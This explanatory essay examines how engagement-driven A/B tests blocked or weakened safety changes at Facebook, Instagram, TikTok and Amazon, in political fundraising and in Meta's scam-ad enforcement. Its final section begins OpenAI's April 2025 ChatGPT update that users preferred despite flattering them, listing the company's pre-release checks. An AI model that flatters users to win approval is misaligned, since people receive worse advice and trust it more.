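In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. One BuzzFeed list about things white people say had received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares, with many people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted all those comments as significant, the ranking gave them as much weight as 480,000 likes. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

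Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties. In an April 2019 report, they described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Parties in Spain told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that had chosen to attack its rivals would have a reason to blame the algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite an outside analysis that found a 43% increase in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. The analysis covers the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, so the conflict may explain much of the rise.

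An ordinary A/B test would have missed most of this effect. A party that starts posting more attacks sends them to everyone, so they also appear in the control group's feeds. Comparing the two groups shows how a ranking selects from existing posts, but not how it changes what people write. The same problem would arise if advertisers or publishers used language models to adapt their posts to a new ranking within days.

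### Who rejected the broader fix

Data scientists at Facebook described the problem in several internal memos. One team warned that the approach was having "unhealthy side effects" on public posts, particularly about news and politics. Researchers also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were especially common among reshared posts. In April 2019 one data scientist proposed limiting posts that had spread beyond the original author's friends and followers.

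The team later focused on downstream MSI, a part of the ranking that raised a post in someone's feed if the algorithm predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Early tests showed that reducing this boost for civic and health information reduced false content. Facebook made that change in spring 2020 and took similar steps in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

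Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these issues, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other subjects. She told colleagues in an April 2020 memo that he was open to testing it but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is her account of the meeting, not Zuckerberg's, but she wrote it at the time for colleagues who would have to act on it.

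MSI was therefore both the success metric for the feed and a guardrail for changes meant to make it safer. If angry reshares earn many points, any change that effectively reduces them will lower the score and tend to fail the guardrail.

Facebook disputed the wider conclusions. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce such problems. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

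### The test that switched off the ranking

In February 2018, a month after Zuckerberg's announcement, a Facebook researcher almost completely switched off the News Feed's ranking for 0.05% of users. The reporter Alex Kantrowitz published the results from a leaked document, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* discusses them.

People without the ranking hid 50% more posts. They saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented, and more posts from groups. Comments and other engagement fell significantly. People also spent more time scrolling, apparently looking for something interesting, and saw more advertisements as they did, so Facebook earned more from them.

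The test counts against two simple explanations of Facebook's behaviour. Ranking by algorithm was doing something useful for these users, since they rejected far more of what they saw without it. Nor was Facebook simply choosing whatever earned the most in the short run, because it kept the ranking despite the extra revenue. (It may well have expected annoyed users to leave eventually, a possibility Techdirt also raises.)

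However, the test compared a ranked feed with an almost unranked one, and Facebook's critics were mostly asking for a different ranking. A feed that gave comments 10 points instead of 30, or dropped the boost for long chains of reshares, would still hide dull posts and put close friends first. The test provides no evidence about such a feed. It also could not show how publishers would behave if nobody had a ranked feed, because publishers were still writing for the other 99.95% of users.

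The users may also have been poorly prepared for the change. Someone who has joined 80 groups over ten years can ignore most of them as long as an algorithm hides their posts. When the posts suddenly appear, it makes sense to hide them, and the rate of hiding might fall after a month. A longer test could have separated the temporary problems of the transition from the lasting problems of an unranked feed.

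As with Bing's degraded search results, the verdict depends on the metric. The test would have been a success if judged by minutes or revenue, but a failure if judged by comments or hidden posts.

### The 2020 experiments on posts that were "bad for the world"

Two years later, Facebook tried to use its ranking to reduce harmful posts. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes a series of experiments called "P(Bad for the World)", where P stands for probability. Facebook had asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world, and posts that reached many people were more likely to be rated bad.

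The team then worked as follows:

1. It trained a model on the survey answers to predict which posts users would call bad for the world.
2. It lowered those posts in people's feeds and compared the results with the existing ranking.
3. The first version reduced the visibility of objectionable posts, but people opened Facebook less often. Facebook calls each opening a session, and executives watch the number closely.
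4. The team tried a second version, which lowered a larger set of posts less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, but sessions and time spent did not fall.
5. Facebook approved the second version.

In a summary on Facebook's internal network, the team wrote that the first version had worked well apart from the fall in sessions, and that this fall had "motivated us to try a different approach". This is the team's own explanation, so it is stronger evidence of its motives than a critic's guess. Roose and colleagues do not say who approved the second version or how far sessions fell.

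Lowering more posts in the feed can prevent fewer views of bad content if each post is lowered less. Suppose the first version cut the views of 100 bad posts by 80% and the second cut the views of 200 bad posts by 25%. If each post would otherwise have had 1,000 views, the first version would prevent 80,000 views and the second 50,000. These numbers are invented, but they match the pattern the team described, in which the second version lowered more posts but left more bad content in the feed.

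The fall in sessions does not prove that the first version was better for users. They might have opened Facebook less because they felt less drawn to quarrels or found the feed less interesting. The survey question was also about the world, not the person answering. Someone can enjoy a post and still think it harms society, or find it upsetting and think people need to see it. Asking both groups whether they were satisfied with their feeds, or happy with the time they had spent, would have helped to interpret the fall.

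Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, said that the company never makes a News Feed change "solely" because of its effect on time spent, and that the people who spoke to the New York Times had no authority over decisions. His first point is compatible with what the team wrote, since a metric can block a change without being the only consideration. The team also cited a fall in sessions, not in time spent, as its reason.

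Concerns other than engagement also stood in the way of such changes. Facebook's staff had built a tool to rank "hate bait" lower, meaning posts that break no rule but attract many hateful comments. According to two people familiar with the discussions, the policy team limited the tool to groups because applying it to pages would mostly have affected right-wing publishers. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this area, disputed that account, saying the tool could punish publishers unfairly for their followers' comments or let opponents damage a page by flooding it with abuse. He also denied that Facebook had shelved the tool because of politics or lost usage.

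Facebook briefly made a stronger change after the US election in November 2020, when Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a score for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees asked whether the "nicer news feed" could stay. Rosen said Facebook had always meant the change to be temporary, while John Hegeman, who oversaw the News Feed, said the company would learn from it.

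### Instagram's Take a Break reminder

At Instagram, which Meta also owns, the dispute was over the default setting for "Take a Break", a feature that suggests a ten-minute pause after someone has been scrolling for a set time. When Meta introduced the feature, users had to switch it on themselves.

George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team from April 2022 to February 2023, testified about the feature in August 2026. He appeared in a federal trial in Oakland, California, in which four US states accused Meta of designing its apps to addict children. One of his first tasks had been to measure how many teenagers used Take a Break. Stanciuc (2026), in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in*, reports two figures from his testimony:

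- Volichenko's team found that fewer than 0.165% of teenage users had switched the reminder on and then taken the break, according to Bloomberg's report from the courtroom.
- A later review put the figure at 0.2%, which Volichenko called a drop in the ocean.

At either rate, no more than about two teenagers in every thousand were using the feature.

Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on by default for younger teenagers, who could then turn it off. People are much more likely to use a feature that is on by default. The team did not get approval. "The tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable," Volichenko testified (also reported in Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). The core metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's products.

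The default mattered to both sides because it determined how many teenagers used the reminder. Suppose the reminder cuts screen time by 10% for anyone who has it on. If 0.2% of teenagers turn it on, average screen time falls by 0.02%, which hardly any test could detect. If it is on by default and half of them leave it on, the average falls by 5%. An optional feature reduces engagement very little and does almost nothing for most users because so few of them turn it on.

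The 5% depends on invented numbers, and Meta's managers also seem to have relied on a forecast. According to Stanciuc, Volichenko described "a lot of fear" that an opt-out safety feature would cause large declines, which several levels of managers would then have had to explain to their superiors. The published testimony does not mention an A/B test of the default setting. If Meta never ran one, it gave up the feature's possible benefits to avoid a loss it had not measured.

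TikTok's test of a similar tool suggests that the loss might have been small. The tool was a prompt that appeared by default after an hour of use in a day. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reports that average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a drop of 1.4%. The figures come from internal documents quoted in a state's lawsuit against TikTok. A project manager had written that the feature's goal was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and the state alleges that TikTok did not return to the problem after the test. According to the public broadcaster BTPM (2024), a TikTok spokesman replied that the material used misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context.

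If a default reminder on Instagram had had an equally small effect, Meta would have lost little, but the average teenager would have benefited little too. A few heavy users might still have benefited more than the average suggests. A randomised test that measured sleep or regret as well as minutes of use could have shown whether they did.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified after Volichenko and acknowledged that few teenagers knew about the reminder, according to CNA's *Instagram head Mosseri, at children's addiction trial, says few teenagers knew* (2026). He objected to the lawyer's focus on one tool, saying that Instagram had launched many safety and wellbeing features and tried to improve them over time. Ortutay reports that the reminder has been on by default for teenagers since Instagram introduced separate accounts for them in 2024.

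Instagram did improve the feature in 2024, which supports part of Mosseri's answer. The change also shows that the default was workable, at least by then. But his reported reply is about how few teenagers used the tool and how many others Instagram offers, and does not address Volichenko's account of why managers turned down the proposal in 2022 or early 2023.

Volichenko's evidence also has limits. He measured the usage figures himself, but he was describing other people's reasons for the refusal, and he left Meta because he felt its values did not match his. He testified that someone had told him the wellbeing team existed mainly to protect the company in future lawsuits, but his second-hand account is not enough to establish such a serious allegation.

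### TikTok's holdout from a safety feature

TikTok chooses the short videos in its feed largely by predicting what each person will watch. In December 2021 the company announced that it was testing ways to interrupt repetitive patterns in the feed. According to Engadget's *Senators press TikTok on 'sinister' experiment*, TikTok said that some subjects, such as extreme dieting or loneliness, might be fine in a single video but "problematic if viewed in clusters".

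By early 2022 TikTok had given the new safeguard to 90% of its US users and kept the other 10%, about 15 million people by Bloomberg's estimate, on the old version as a holdout. The holdout became public on 4 August 2026, when Olivia Carville described a confidential TikTok document in Bloomberg Businessweek. *The Headline Shook Me*, a blog post from No One Planned This, reprints her article in full.

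TikTok's staff wrote in the document that, in deciding how many users to include, they had to weigh safety against "the ability to measure impact on DAU", meaning the number of daily active users. This is good evidence that measuring engagement was one purpose of the holdout, though not necessarily the only one. TikTok told Businessweek that the test was a routine check of whether safety changes were working as intended.

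A large holdout is mainly useful for detecting small effects. The sample-size rule for the banner assumed two equal groups. With n₁ people in one group and n₂ in the other, the smallest change a test will detect 80% of the time is

d = 2.8 × √(p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Suppose TikTok had 150 million US users and 60% of them opened the app on a given day. The table shows what holdouts of different sizes could detect from one day's data.

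| Holdout | People without the safeguard | Smallest detectable change in daily use | Equivalent number of daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15 million | 0.04 percentage points | 56,000 |
| 1% | 1.5 million | 0.11 percentage points | 170,000 |
| 0.1% | 150,000 | 0.35 percentage points | 530,000 |

Withholding the safeguard from ten times as many people makes the estimate about three times as precise.

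Checking whether the safeguard worked would probably have needed far fewer people. If one user in 100 normally received long runs of distressing videos and the safeguard halved that share, the rule for equal groups gives about 6,300 people per group to detect the difference. If the problem affected only one user in 10,000, the test would need about 640,000 per group, still less than half of a 1% holdout. These rates are assumptions, but they suggest that 15 million people were needed only to measure very small effects, such as those on daily use.

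The document recommended reducing the holdout to less than 1% and keeping each user in it for seven days instead of six months or a year. An update warned that a holdout one-tenth the size still left at least 1.8 million US users without the safeguard and at risk. The shorter period would help each of them, but if TikTok drew a new 1% every week, about half of all users could spend a week without the safeguard within a year. A seven-day test would also miss effects that build up slowly.

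A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Businessweek that such tests are common in the industry but that he had not known about this one. He thought the control group was much too large and should not have included minors or dangerous content such as videos about suicide. TikTok did not directly address those criticisms, according to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*.

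### The review of Chase Nasca's account

Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York state, was in the holdout. TikTok's software selected his account at random on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide the following month.

TikTok did not examine his account until March 2023, when Businessweek asked the company about his death for an earlier article. Members of its safety and algorithm teams then wrote the 14-page document that later revealed the holdout. They reviewed 7,563 videos TikTok had served him in the last two weeks of his life. About 73% followed TikTok's rules but had themes such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness or sadness over a breakup. Almost 10% broke the rules.

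The reviewers concluded that the account "fell into a filter bubble", meaning the feed kept recommending the same kind of content. Many of the user's searches had been about sport and comedy, but he had also looked for songs about loneliness and hopelessness, and the reviewers thought those searches had probably prompted more videos on the same themes. They wrote that TikTok's measures against filter bubbles "did not take effect on this user by design".

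This shows that he was in the group without the safeguard and that his feed was full of distressing material, but not that the missing safeguard, or TikTok, caused his death. One person's history cannot show what would have happened if TikTok had put him in the other group. The safeguard might have broken up the sequence of videos, or it might have missed many of them. A person already in distress may also seek out sad videos and watch them for longer, and this kind of feed responds by offering more. In that case, distress would lead to the videos as well as result from them, and the viewing record alone cannot separate the two effects.

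The videos that broke TikTok's rules also show a separate failure of moderation. TikTok bans such videos for everyone, so it should have removed them whether or not the account was in a holdout.

Because TikTok chose the 10% at random, comparing their feeds with those of the other 90% would show how much the safeguard reduced long runs of distressing videos, including among teenagers. Businessweek's August article does not include this comparison or report what happened to daily use. Comparing feeds would not show the effect on mental health unless TikTok had also asked users how they were.

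### TikTok's answers

TikTok told Businessweek that it was "deeply committed to the safety and well-being of users", especially teenagers, and that it invested heavily in detecting and removing content that broke its rules. It also said it had refined how it ran such tests since 2022, but gave no details.

In 2023, members of Congress sent TikTok written questions after a hearing, asking it to list all cases in which A/B testing of its algorithm had harmed users. TikTok replied that its rules applied to everything on the platform, including content shown during A/B tests, and that it did not believe use of TikTok had caused any user's suicide. These answers, dated two months after the internal review, did not mention the holdout. TikTok could honestly dispute that the test caused harm, but members of Congress could not judge that for themselves without knowing the test existed.

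On 19 August 2026, US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal sent TikTok a letter with 13 questions (Senator Blackburn's office, 2026). They asked for the full results, the number of minors in each group, and every metric TikTok had used. They also asked whether TikTok had ever dropped or changed a safety feature because of its effect on engagement, and whether it still withholds safety features from minors in tests.

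Some claims in the senators' letter go beyond the evidence. They wrote that TikTok "appeared fixated" on engagement and "presumably intentionally" included minors. The document describes random selection, which would include minors unless someone excluded them. TikTok's staff may have decided not to exclude them or never considered it, and the senators themselves asked which was true.

The next day, Carville (2026) reported in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* that TikTok had not responded to a request for comment on the letter. The deadline was 1 September. A day later, Roman (2026) reported in *Blumenthal questions TikTok about safety features* that Blumenthal was demanding answers. On 5 September, *Bloomberg* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Cretalive, covered Businessweek's publication of the document. Its headline called this the secret document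 that TikTok did not want two senators to see. TikTok does not appear to have answered the 13 questions publicly.

The company also withdrew from a public meeting with a House committee on 27 August. The meeting was to be about national security, but according to the committee's chairman, TikTok said it could not answer questions on child safety because of a legal settlement between Meta and several states (House Select Committee on China, *TikTok Backs Out of House Meeting to Avoid Kids Safety Questions*, 2026).

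### How engagement decided the outcome

In most of these cases, staff had measured the problem before managers decided what to do. Facebook had surveys of feed quality and a model that could find posts users thought were bad for the world. Instagram knew that almost no teenagers used its reminder. TikTok staff had identified the danger of repetitive content and built a safeguard against it, although the detailed review of one account came only after a reporter's inquiry.

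The effect on engagement then usually decided the outcome. Facebook kept the weaker version of its "bad for the world" ranking because the stronger one reduced sessions, and Zuckerberg would not extend the limits on reshares if MSI fell materially. Instagram's managers rejected the default reminder because they expected it to reduce engagement. In each case, a change meant to protect users had to pass an engagement guardrail. None of the accounts describes an equivalent rule that changes that raised engagement must not harm users' wellbeing.

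TikTok differs in that it gave most users the safeguard without waiting for the holdout to finish. Its wish to measure engagement helped determine how many people went without the safeguard and for how long.

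## Tests in advertising, sales pages and fundraising

Companies usually judge sales pages by conversions, and political campaigns judge fundraising emails in much the same way. Purchases and donations cost people money, so they seem to be better evidence than clicks that people got something they wanted. But people can also subscribe by pressing a button they thought would do something else, and a test that counts sign-ups records each of these as a success.

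### Amazon's tests of clearer sign-up pages

Amazon Prime is a subscription that costs $139 a year in the United States and includes fast delivery and streaming video. Many people join while paying for something else. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that millions had joined without meaning to. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023) describes several years of tests and the decisions that followed. It quotes many internal Amazon documents, but it is one side's case, and the FTC chose the quotations.

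Amazon showed shoppers who were not Prime members a page with a large orange button that in 2018 read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Pressing it enrolled them in Prime, usually through a free trial that became a paid subscription unless they cancelled. To decline, they had to find a less prominent link.

In 2018 a team at Amazon tested three changes on a small share of US customers:

- The button read "Start your 30-day FREE trial" instead of offering free shipping.
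- The link for declining read "No Thanks" instead of "Continue without fast, free shipping".
- The price and the automatic renewal appeared outside the small print.

Sign-ups fell, but the public version of the complaint redacts by how much. In September 2018 executives met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. A separate design group, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer frustrations it removed, supported the changes. The Prime division, which Amazon judged largely by its number of subscribers, opposed them. It controlled the pages and ended the project.

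The design group then appealed to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice-president with authority over both sides. In June 2019, according to the FTC, he told the Prime division to improve the pages as much as it could, but only "while not hurting signups". Facebook had set a similar condition when its staff wanted to limit harmful reshares. At Amazon the condition was especially hard to meet because accidental sign-ups counted towards the total, so a clearer page had to gain at least one new deliberate sign-up for every accidental one it prevented.

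In a 2020 memo, staff in the Prime division called Amazon's approach short-sighted because experiments had compared each change with the existing page and looked mainly at sign-ups and paid members. They proposed considering members' trust as well. Neil Lindsay, the executive then responsible for Prime, agreed at first, and in September 2020 Amazon introduced a "No thanks" button, a visible price and a clearer label on the sign-up button. Subscriptions fell again. By November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals, and in December Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, the vice-president who ran the programme, reversed the changes.

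Some designers and researchers asked Ghani to reconsider. In January 2021 he wrote to Lindsay that the September changes were close to the "minimum bar" for improvement but still had "a significant negative impact". Amazon made lasting changes only after the FTC opened an investigation in March 2021, and the FTC attributes them to pressure from itself and European regulators.

Business Insider's *How Amazon tricked people into Prime memberships* had reported the same basic result before the FTC did, citing leaked documents that showed clearer wording brought fewer sign-ups. But the result does not show how many of the lost sign-ups were accidental. "Start your 30-day FREE trial" is a more accurate label than "Get FREE two-day shipping", but it is also less tempting to someone who needs a parcel quickly, so some of the people who didn't join might have been happy members.

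Amazon had better evidence on this point. When it surveyed people who had cancelled, some said they had never meant to join. In September 2020 it also estimated how many members did not know they had subscribed. These figures are also blacked out in the complaint.

According to the FTC, Lindsay gave designers a different argument, that people who joined Prime without knowing it would see how good it was and stay, so Amazon was "okay" with the situation. Some no doubt stayed because they liked the service, but others stayed because they never noticed the charge, and a count of continuing members does not show how many were in each group.

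### How Amazon measured its cancellation pages

Amazon called its online cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. To cancel on a computer, a member had to click at least six times and go through three pages of reminders, discounts and other options. Most of the buttons led out of the process without ending the membership.

The FTC alleges that Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented. Someone who noticed a useful benefit and decided to stay counted as a success, and so did someone who got lost. Amazon's designers knew that some customers left the process early because they wrongly thought they had finished. Later use of Prime helps to separate the two groups, and the complaint says that some of the people who started to cancel but didn't finish used no Prime services in the next thirty days. (It blacks out the share.)

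B&T's *Amazon Prime Called Out For Its Dodgy Subscription Cancellation Process*, citing Business Insider, reports that cancellations fell 14% after Amazon introduced the process in 2017. This seems to be a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised test, so other changes that year could have contributed.

*Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* (Sisco and Day, 2025) reports that Amazon's lawyer, Moez Kaba, told the jury that cancelling Prime took about 40 seconds before a 2023 redesign and 21 to 24 seconds afterwards. If the average covers only completed cancellations, it leaves out everyone who gave up or never found the right page, the people the FTC was most concerned about.

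### Amazon's defence and the settlement

Amazon argued in its trial brief that it "has always been transparent about Prime's terms", according to MediaPost's *Amazon, FTC Battle Over 'Dark Patterns'*. Kaba said the FTC had cherry-picked internal documents and that unintended sign-ups mostly affected a small portion of customers. Several employees testified that few people joined by accident, and Amazon had survey evidence that customers understood the pages.

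A week before the settlement, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them all of Prime's terms. He left the central questions to the jury: whether the terms were clear, whether customers had knowingly agreed to join, and whether cancelling was simple. The two sides settled on 25 September 2025, days into the trial, so the jury never answered them.

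Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The total is about a tenth of the $25 billion that Prime collects in subscription fees each year, according to the complaint. Amazon admitted no guilt (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025) and said that it and its executives "have always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025).

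The number of accidental members is still uncertain. The FTC's lawyer told the jury that Amazon had enrolled more than 35 million people without their consent, according to a longer version of Sisco and Day's report in Transport Topics. After the settlement, the FTC used 35 million for a larger group that also included people whose cancellation was delayed.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) requires Amazon to give customers a clear way to decline, mention Prime in the wording that invites them to join, and always show the price and automatic renewal on the sign-up page. These design rules closely resemble the changes Amazon made in September 2020 and reversed that winter.

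The order also contains a rough way to count unwanted sign-ups. Amazon had to send automatic refunds of up to $51 to people who joined through the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025 and used no more than three Prime benefits in a twelve-month period. A company could count the people who sign up but rarely use the service for each variant in a test. This count would be imperfect, since someone may gladly pay for Prime to get one urgent delivery, and someone who joined by accident may watch a few films. But it would have given Amazon's managers a reason to favour the clearer page, which the number of sign-ups could not.

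### Pre-ticked donation boxes

In April 2021 Shane Goldmacher reported in the New York Times (*How Trump Steered Supporters Into Unwitting Donations*) that Donald Trump's campaign had made online donations recur by default. From September 2020, a pre-ticked box on the donation page authorised weekly payments until the election unless the donor unticked it. The campaign later added a second pre-ticked box that doubled the contribution, and made the explanation easier to miss by surrounding it with text in bold and capital letters.

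In the last two and a half months of 2020, Donald Trump's campaign and its allied Republican committees made more than 530,000 online refunds, worth $64.3 million. Joe Biden's campaign and the equivalent Democratic committees made 37,000, worth $5.6 million. Over the whole year, the Trump operation refunded 10.7% of what it raised through its donation platform, while the Biden operation refunded 2.2%. All campaigns make some refunds, such as to donors who exceed the legal limit, but that would hardly explain such a large difference.

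A Trump spokesman, Jason Miller, pointed out that less than 1% of the transactions had led to a formal dispute with a credit card company. This figure and the refund figure can both be right, because a donor has to notice the charge and dispute it through the bank, while a refund may need only a phone call. A campaign that used disputes as its guardrail metric would have found little wrong with the page.

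Goldmacher links the boxes to a shortage of cash. The appeal grew more prominent and the explanation less prominent, as we would expect if the campaign had been testing versions and keeping those that raised most. But we would expect the same from a campaign that was just desperate for money. The refunds show that the design took money from people who didn't want to give it, whether or not the design came from testing.

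### Campaign emails

The evidence on political emails has a similar gap. *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, by Arunesh Mathur and colleagues, examines more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organisations in the 2020 US elections. The researchers measured six tactics senders used to get their emails opened, three of which actively deceived recipients. An earlier version of the study covered 100,000 emails, most of which used at least one of the six tactics, according to GESIS's *New research project reveals manipulative practices in political emails*. MediaPost's *Political Email Campaigns Use 'Devious' Fundraising Tactics, Princeton Study Finds* gives the example of a "From:" line written to make the email look like part of a conversation the recipient was already having.

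The study describes what campaigns sent, which doesn't show whether a given email won a test. Campaigns share consultants and copy one another, so a tactic can spread widely after one test or without any.

Barack Obama's 2012 campaign found some of its email tactics through testing, as Joshua Green described that year in the Businessweek article *The Science Behind Those Obama Campaign E-Mails*. The campaign tried up to 18 versions of an email on small groups of supporters, then sent the best one to the rest. One winning email, with the subject line "I will be outspent", raised more than $2.6 million. Staff also found that casual subject lines that could have come from a friend, such as "Hey", worked especially well.

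Testing therefore favoured worried appeals for money and subject lines that looked personal. A subject line that fakes a conversation is only slightly different from "Hey", and it would probably win a test on how many people open the email. So testing could plausibly explain the deceptive "From:" lines, but the study does not show that campaigns arrived at them that way.

### Which headlines won at Upworthy

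Headline tests provide better evidence because researchers can also see the losing versions. Upworthy, whose tests Jung and An used, released the records of 32,487 tests, which J. Nathan Matias and colleagues describe in *The Upworthy Research Archive* (2021).

Claire Robertson and colleagues used these tests in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023) to study emotional wording. They compared about 105,000 headline versions, which had received 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it.

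The effect of one negative word is small. The average click-through rate was about 1.5%, so a 2.3% relative increase means about 35 extra clicks per 100,000 views. By the sample-size rule, a single test would need about 1.9 million views of each headline to detect this reliably, so an editor could not tell from one result that negative wording was helping. But over thousands of tests, the more negative headline would win slightly more often than chance, and if a site always ran the winner, its headlines would gradually become more negative without anyone intending it.

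A negative headline can be accurate, and an article about a famine shouldn't have a cheerful one. But a language model trained on the test results could learn the same small preference for negative headlines and apply it to every headline it writes, including those for stories where a negative slant would be wrong.

More encouragingly, Hillary Shulman, David Markowitz and Todd Rogers found in *Reading dies in complexity* (2024) that simpler headlines, with common words and more readable phrasing, got more clicks both in the archive's Upworthy tests and at the Washington Post. Question marks also put Upworthy's readers off, so testing would have steered an editor towards plain statements and away from questions, a standard clickbait device.

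### Meta's limits on action against scam advertisements

An advertising platform's software continuously tests advertisements and shows more of the ones that people respond to, which can include scams with tempting offers. The platform has to decide how much revenue it will give up to remove them.

In November 2025 Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on internal Meta documents in *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*. In late 2024 Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. Because Meta personalises advertising, people who clicked on a scam ad were likely to see more of them.

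According to the documents, in the first half of 2025 the team that vetted suspicious advertisers was not allowed to take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. This was a guardrail on revenue, like Grandinetti's condition on sign-ups. If the 10% projection was anywhere near right, the team could remove only a small part of the problem before reaching the limit.

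Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective view of the company's work. He called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate advertisements, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He added that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by 58% over 18 months. That fall would indicate a real improvement if users were as likely to recognise and report scams as before.

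Meta also had a reasonable argument for some caution. A threshold below 95% would catch more fraud but also ban more honest businesses, some of which depend on the platform for most of their customers. That is a reason to check suspicious advertisers more carefully, perhaps with human reviewers, but it doesn't justify a cap based on revenue, because the revenue Meta loses from bans doesn't show how many of the banned businesses were honest.

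### Are winning AI-written advertisements more misleading?

As of December 2026, no published field study appears to have checked whether AI-written advertisements that win on clicks are more misleading than the ones they beat. Meta didn't check accuracy in its test of AdLlama, the experiments with simulated shoppers gave mixed results, and Javo's developers had trained it not to invent claims.

A company could use its own records to check whether its tests favour false or exaggerated claims. It would take the winning and losing texts from a few thousand past tests, and reviewers who didn't know which text had won would check both against the facts about the product. If the winners contained more such claims, the tests were favouring them. The company could also see whether the problem was worse in AI-written texts than in human ones.

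### Counting refunds and unwanted sign-ups

A clearer page can also sell better, as Amazon's credit card offer did once it showed shoppers how much they would save. When a clearer page sells less, the test result can still depend on the metric used.

In this example with invented numbers, the language-learning company tests a clearer payment page for its $15-a-month course and shows each version to 10,000 people. A subscriber who meant to join is worth $100 over a year, and one who joined by accident pays $45 before noticing. If the accidental subscriber asks for a refund, the company returns the $45 and spends $20 on staff time.

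| | Old page | Clearer page |
|---|---|---|
| Total sign-ups | 500 | 420 |
| Accidental sign-ups | 100 | 10 |
| Deliberate sign-ups | 400 | 410 |
| Value if 20% of accidental subscribers get refunds | $43,200 | $41,320 |
| Value if 80% of accidental subscribers get refunds | $39,300 | $40,930 |

The clearer page gets 16% fewer sign-ups, although slightly more people chose the course on purpose. It still loses after refunds are subtracted if only a fifth of accidental subscribers claim them, and it wins only if more than about 52% do. Refunds are therefore a good measure of harm only if most of the people harmed notice the charge and can easily get their money back. A company that makes refunds difficult will also make its misleading pages look better in tests.

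The team can avoid this problem by giving accidental sign-ups no value, whether or not anyone claims a refund. It first has to estimate how many there are. It could count subscribers who open no lessons in the first month, but this number is easy to manipulate. The FTC alleges that Amazon encouraged people who had joined Prime by accident to start using its benefits, which would make them look like willing members without fixing the page. A more direct method is to write to a random sample of new subscribers the next day, tell them what they will pay and when, and ask whether they meant to join. The message should include a one-click refund so that anyone who didn't can leave at once.

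## The ChatGPT update that won its A/B test and was withdrawn

Bad advice from a chatbot is harder to detect than a misleading sales page, which can lead to refunds and unused subscriptions. Someone who gets bad advice along with a compliment may give it a thumbs-up and come back the next day. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that users had preferred in an A/B test, then began a full rollback three days after completing the release. Outsiders can follow this case more closely than most because OpenAI published a fairly frank account of the decision and the New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

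### Four checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the checks the company ran on each new version of ChatGPT at the time:

1. In offline evaluations, the model answered fixed sets of questions that tested its maths, coding, chat quality and personality. No users took part.
2. Experienced staff talked with the model and judged whether it seemed helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally called these sessions "vibe checks".
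3. Safety evaluations could block a release. They mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, along with the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
4. A small share of users then received the new version in an A/B test. OpenAI compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies shown side by side, and how much they used ChatGPT.

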